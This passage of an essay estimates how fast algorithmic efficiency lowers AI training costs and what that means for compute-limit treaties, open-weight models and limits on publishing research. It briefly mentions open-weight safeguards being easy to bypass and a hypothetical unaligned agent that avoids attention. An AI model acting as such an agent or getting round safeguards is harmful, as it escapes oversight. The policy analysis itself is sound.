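One pair of models makes this rate seem more plausible. Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B appeared about seven and a half months after its Qwen2.5-72B, took roughly a tenth of the computation to train and did better on the tests. But the lines are often based on very few models, and the rates for individual scores range from 2 to about 30,000 times a year. The fastest line starts with Grok 3, which used a great deal of computation. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same band about a week later with much less, an implausibly large drop to attribute to a week of better algorithms.

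A critic in the discussion of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* added that developers increasingly train models to do well on benchmarks, and that reasoning models move some of the cost from training to use. The critic still thought 3 times a year was too low for catch-up progress. For the following year, the author expected a 20-fold fall at one high score and the critic expected about 13-fold, so they disagreed more about the method than about the likely result.

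Ho and colleagues' 2025 estimate excludes models known to have learned from stronger ones, while MIRI's 2025 estimate includes them. Including them is better for predicting how soon others could copy a dangerous system. But the first developer to build one will have no stronger system to imitate, so the lower estimates are a better guide to that developer's costs.

Newer work hasn't settled the question. The Epoch AI essay, more recent than either 2025 estimate, gives a best guess of a factor of 10 a year, with an 80 per cent chance that the figure is between 2 and 50. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (October 2026) pools four estimates and uses a factor of 1.9 a year as the lower end of its range. *The Price of Progress* (2025) measures what users pay to run models and finds that the price of a given benchmark result falls by a factor of 5 to 10 a year, but only by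 about 3 after allowing for competition and cheaper chips.

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three estimates of the halving time, all between six and eight months. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because one was based on how well models predict text, another on the price of using them, and the third was a guess by Anthropic's chief executive.

### What happens to a billion-dollar system

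Suppose an ability costs $1 billion to train today. If the computation it needs falls by a factor of *g* each year, the cost after *t* years is $1 billion divided by *g*^*t*.

| Yearly gain | Source of the rate | Cost after five years | If chips also improve by 49% a year | Years until it costs $1 million, with no improvement in chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | Ho and colleagues, 2024 | $4.1 million | $560,000 | 6.3 |
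| 6 times | Ho and colleagues, 2025 | $129,000 | $17,500 | 3.9 |
| 10 times | Epoch AI | $10,000 | $1,400 | 3.0 |
| 16 times | MIRI, median | $950 | $130 | 2.5 |

Small differences in the rate greatly change the projected cost. Within the 2024 estimate's confidence interval alone, the cost after five years ranges from $97,000 to $55 million. At a catch-up rate of 60 times a year, the system would cost $1.29 after five years. That is implausibly low, which is a good reason not to project a catch-up rate that far ahead.

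Two years is a safer period, and Yudkowsky forecast that five other groups would catch up with the first in that time. With a threefold gain each year and chips improving by 49 per cent a year, the cost falls about twentyfold in two years. His forecast then requires only that five groups have a twentieth of the leader's budget, which doesn't seem far-fetched.

Besides money, a group needs efficient methods. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) reports that some developers need up to 61 times as much computation as others to reach the same level. A group without the leader's methods could lose the whole benefit of those two years.

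### Why the fall may not continue

Ho and colleagues estimate that if efficiency had improved at a steady rate from 2014 to 2023, the improvement would have been worth about 22,000 times more computation. They found no gain as large as 10,000-fold in their data, and no compelling evidence that very small models could match much larger ones by using every modern technique. Epoch AI compares GPT-2 with DeepSeek-V3, which came out almost six years later. If efficiency had improved tenfold each year, DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times more efficient, yet the two designs aren't very different.

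One explanation is that the biggest improvements help most in training runs that use a lot of computation. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compares the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the older type of network it replaced. The transformer was 6.3 times more efficient in a training run of 10¹⁵ arithmetic operations and 26 times more efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. If the trend continues to 10²³ operations, the combined gain from all the improvements is more than 20,000-fold. Most of that comes from the transformer and from a better balance between model size and training data.

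Someone with a small budget benefits much less from such improvements. However, the researchers ran no experiments above 10¹⁸ operations, so the result for large models depends on a very long extrapolation.

The rates also leave out costs that may not fall. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions on data, including the simulated tasks they train their models on. A follower can avoid some of this expense by copying a stronger model's answers, but only if such a model exists and its owner lets outsiders use it.

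### Released weights

Followers don't have to train their own model if another developer releases one with open weights. Epoch AI found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The gap on its index of general ability was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

In July, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that open-weight models lagged closed ones by four to seven months in cyber ability, down from six to ten months in earlier tests. The best open-weight model it tested was GLM-5.2, released in June by the Chinese company Z.ai. GLM-5.2 matched a closed model from February on short security tasks, but only one from the previous November on longer simulated attacks. The lag is therefore longer for the many-step work that a dangerous agent would have to do.

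Epoch AI put the cyber lag at six to seven months for the newer GLM-5.3 in a 16 October *Data Insights* entry, so the gap may not be closing steadily. CAISI, the American government's testing centre, also judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable in cyber work than the strongest closed American models.

Four to seven months is very little time for a pivotal task. ARIA's security teams would complete only two or three eight-week cycles before an open-weight model caught up. After that, nobody could recall the weights or control who used them. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports that the open models are also much cheaper to run and that their safeguards are easy to bypass.

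The lag could change, however, because it depends on companies choosing to publish models that are expensive to train. A company or government could stop publication if it thought the next model was too dangerous, but this would work only if every developer near the frontier withheld its models, because a single release would make a comparable model publicly available.

### Evidence on the other side

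Matching an old model gets cheaper while building the best new one gets more expensive. The Epoch AI dashboard shows the cost of frontier training runs growing 3.5 times a year and their computation growing 5 times a year. If costs kept growing at that rate, the price of a frontier run would rise from $1 billion to $525 billion in five years, which seems implausibly high, whereas MIRI's $1.29 seems implausibly low.

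Soares's claim can still be true, because he was talking only about the cost of an unaligned AGI. But if such a system needs far more computation than anybody has used so far, only a few rich companies or governments will be able to build the first one. Overseers would have only those few developers to watch until one succeeded. *Is there "Secret Sauce"* supports this in part. It attributes most progress at the frontier to larger training runs, which grew almost 5,000-fold, while efficiency gains shared by all developers came to only 7.5-fold. It also finds that technical progress has its largest effects below the frontier, where the followers are.

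Defenders get the same savings as attackers. Cheaper models let them search more code for flaws, and Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate OpenAI's agents when commercial models refused. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* that a defence which stops one attack can stop millions more. A critic, Papadatos, replies that a hospital can't change its tactics in a week the way a ransomware gang can. The slow repairs to open-source software support Papadatos's argument, because cheaper computation doesn't give volunteers the time to install fixes.

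Epoch AI and Ipsos polled American adults in June and September 2026 and found no detectable rise in the share who had experienced a cyber incident. This is reassuring about everyday crime, but it is weak evidence about the risk of rare attacks on power grids or of an agent that avoids attention.

These measurements also don't directly capture the danger that Soares describes. Researchers can track the cost of reaching a benchmark score because models have already reached it. Nobody knows what score, if any, corresponds to an unaligned general agent, or what such an agent would cost today. The estimates are good evidence that the cost is falling, but poor evidence about when a particular group could afford one.

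### A legal limit that has to fall

MIRI's draft agreement would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ operations. That limit is very strict by today's standards, since the largest runs have probably passed 10²⁶ operations, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). But if efficiency triples each year, a developer could match one of today's 10²⁶-operation models within the limit after about four years. If efficiency grows tenfold each year, that would take two years.

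Barnett, who works at MIRI, therefore says that governments would have to lower the limit as efficiency improved. The table shows how far the limit would have to fall if 10²⁴ operations is exactly right today. It also shows how long 16 H100s, the largest group of chips that the agreement leaves unmonitored, would take to train a system that now needs 10²⁴ operations.

| Yearly gain | Limit after two years | Time on 16 H100s after two years | Limit after five years |
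|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10²⁴ | 4 years | 10²⁴ |
| 3 times | 1.1 × 10²³ | 5 months | 4.1 × 10²¹ |
| 6 times | 2.8 × 10²² | 40 days | 1.3 × 10²⁰ |
| 10 times | 10²² | 2 weeks | 10¹⁹ |
| 16 times | 3.9 × 10²¹ | 6 days | 9.5 × 10¹⁷ |

Lowering the limit in the treaty is easy, but enforcing the lower limit isn't, because once a small group of chips can train a dangerous model within weeks, inspectors have to find and monitor small groups as well as data centres. Barnett thinks the whole approach would probably become infeasible if a single consumer graphics card were enough to train such a model. A lower limit would also restrict more work that is harmless, including training specialised models for AI services, unless inspectors could reliably recognise and exempt safe projects.

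The limit on computation might itself slow the fall in the cost of unsafe systems. If the largest efficiency gains appear only in large training runs, developers who can't do such runs will miss them. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) says that under an extreme version of this assumption, capabilities would eventually stop rising if computation stopped growing. It adds that researchers under a long-term cap might look for algorithms that make better use of small runs, as some academics already do. The past rate of progress is therefore an uncertain guide to how quickly a government would have to tighten its limit.

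### Limits on publishing research

Barnett expects governments would need some restrictions on AI research to restrain development for more than a few months. He considers continued algorithmic progress almost impossible to reverse, since nobody can make people forget a better method.

Keeping a new method secret could still delay its spread. A few discoveries account for much of the progress, and Ho and colleagues estimated that the transformer was equivalent to nearly two years of ordinary improvement. If its inventors hadn't published it, other developers might have been set back by up to that long, or less if someone had soon rediscovered it. The large differences in efficiency between developers suggest that companies already keep valuable methods to themselves.

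However, a censor would have trouble choosing what to withhold. An OpenAI researcher quoted by Epoch AI says that many ideas look good in small experiments and fail in large ones, and others may show their value only in large models. Restrictions on publishing also wouldn't stop a company from using its own discoveries, or its rivals from hiring its staff and training on its models' answers. The restrictions would make it harder for outsiders to check safety claims unless governments exempted that research.

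Barnett proposes restricting the research itself, because new methods could weaken a limit on computation after governments had agreed on it. Ideally, the restrictions would cover only work that increases general abilities. Inspectors could interview researchers, as in MIRI's draft agreement. But some researchers could move to countries that refuse to cooperate, and governments may not let foreign inspectors into classified programmes. Barnett also warns that restrictions on human researchers would achieve far less once AI systems could do the research. Claude already leads a quarter of Anthropic's AI research, so governments may not have long to try such restrictions.
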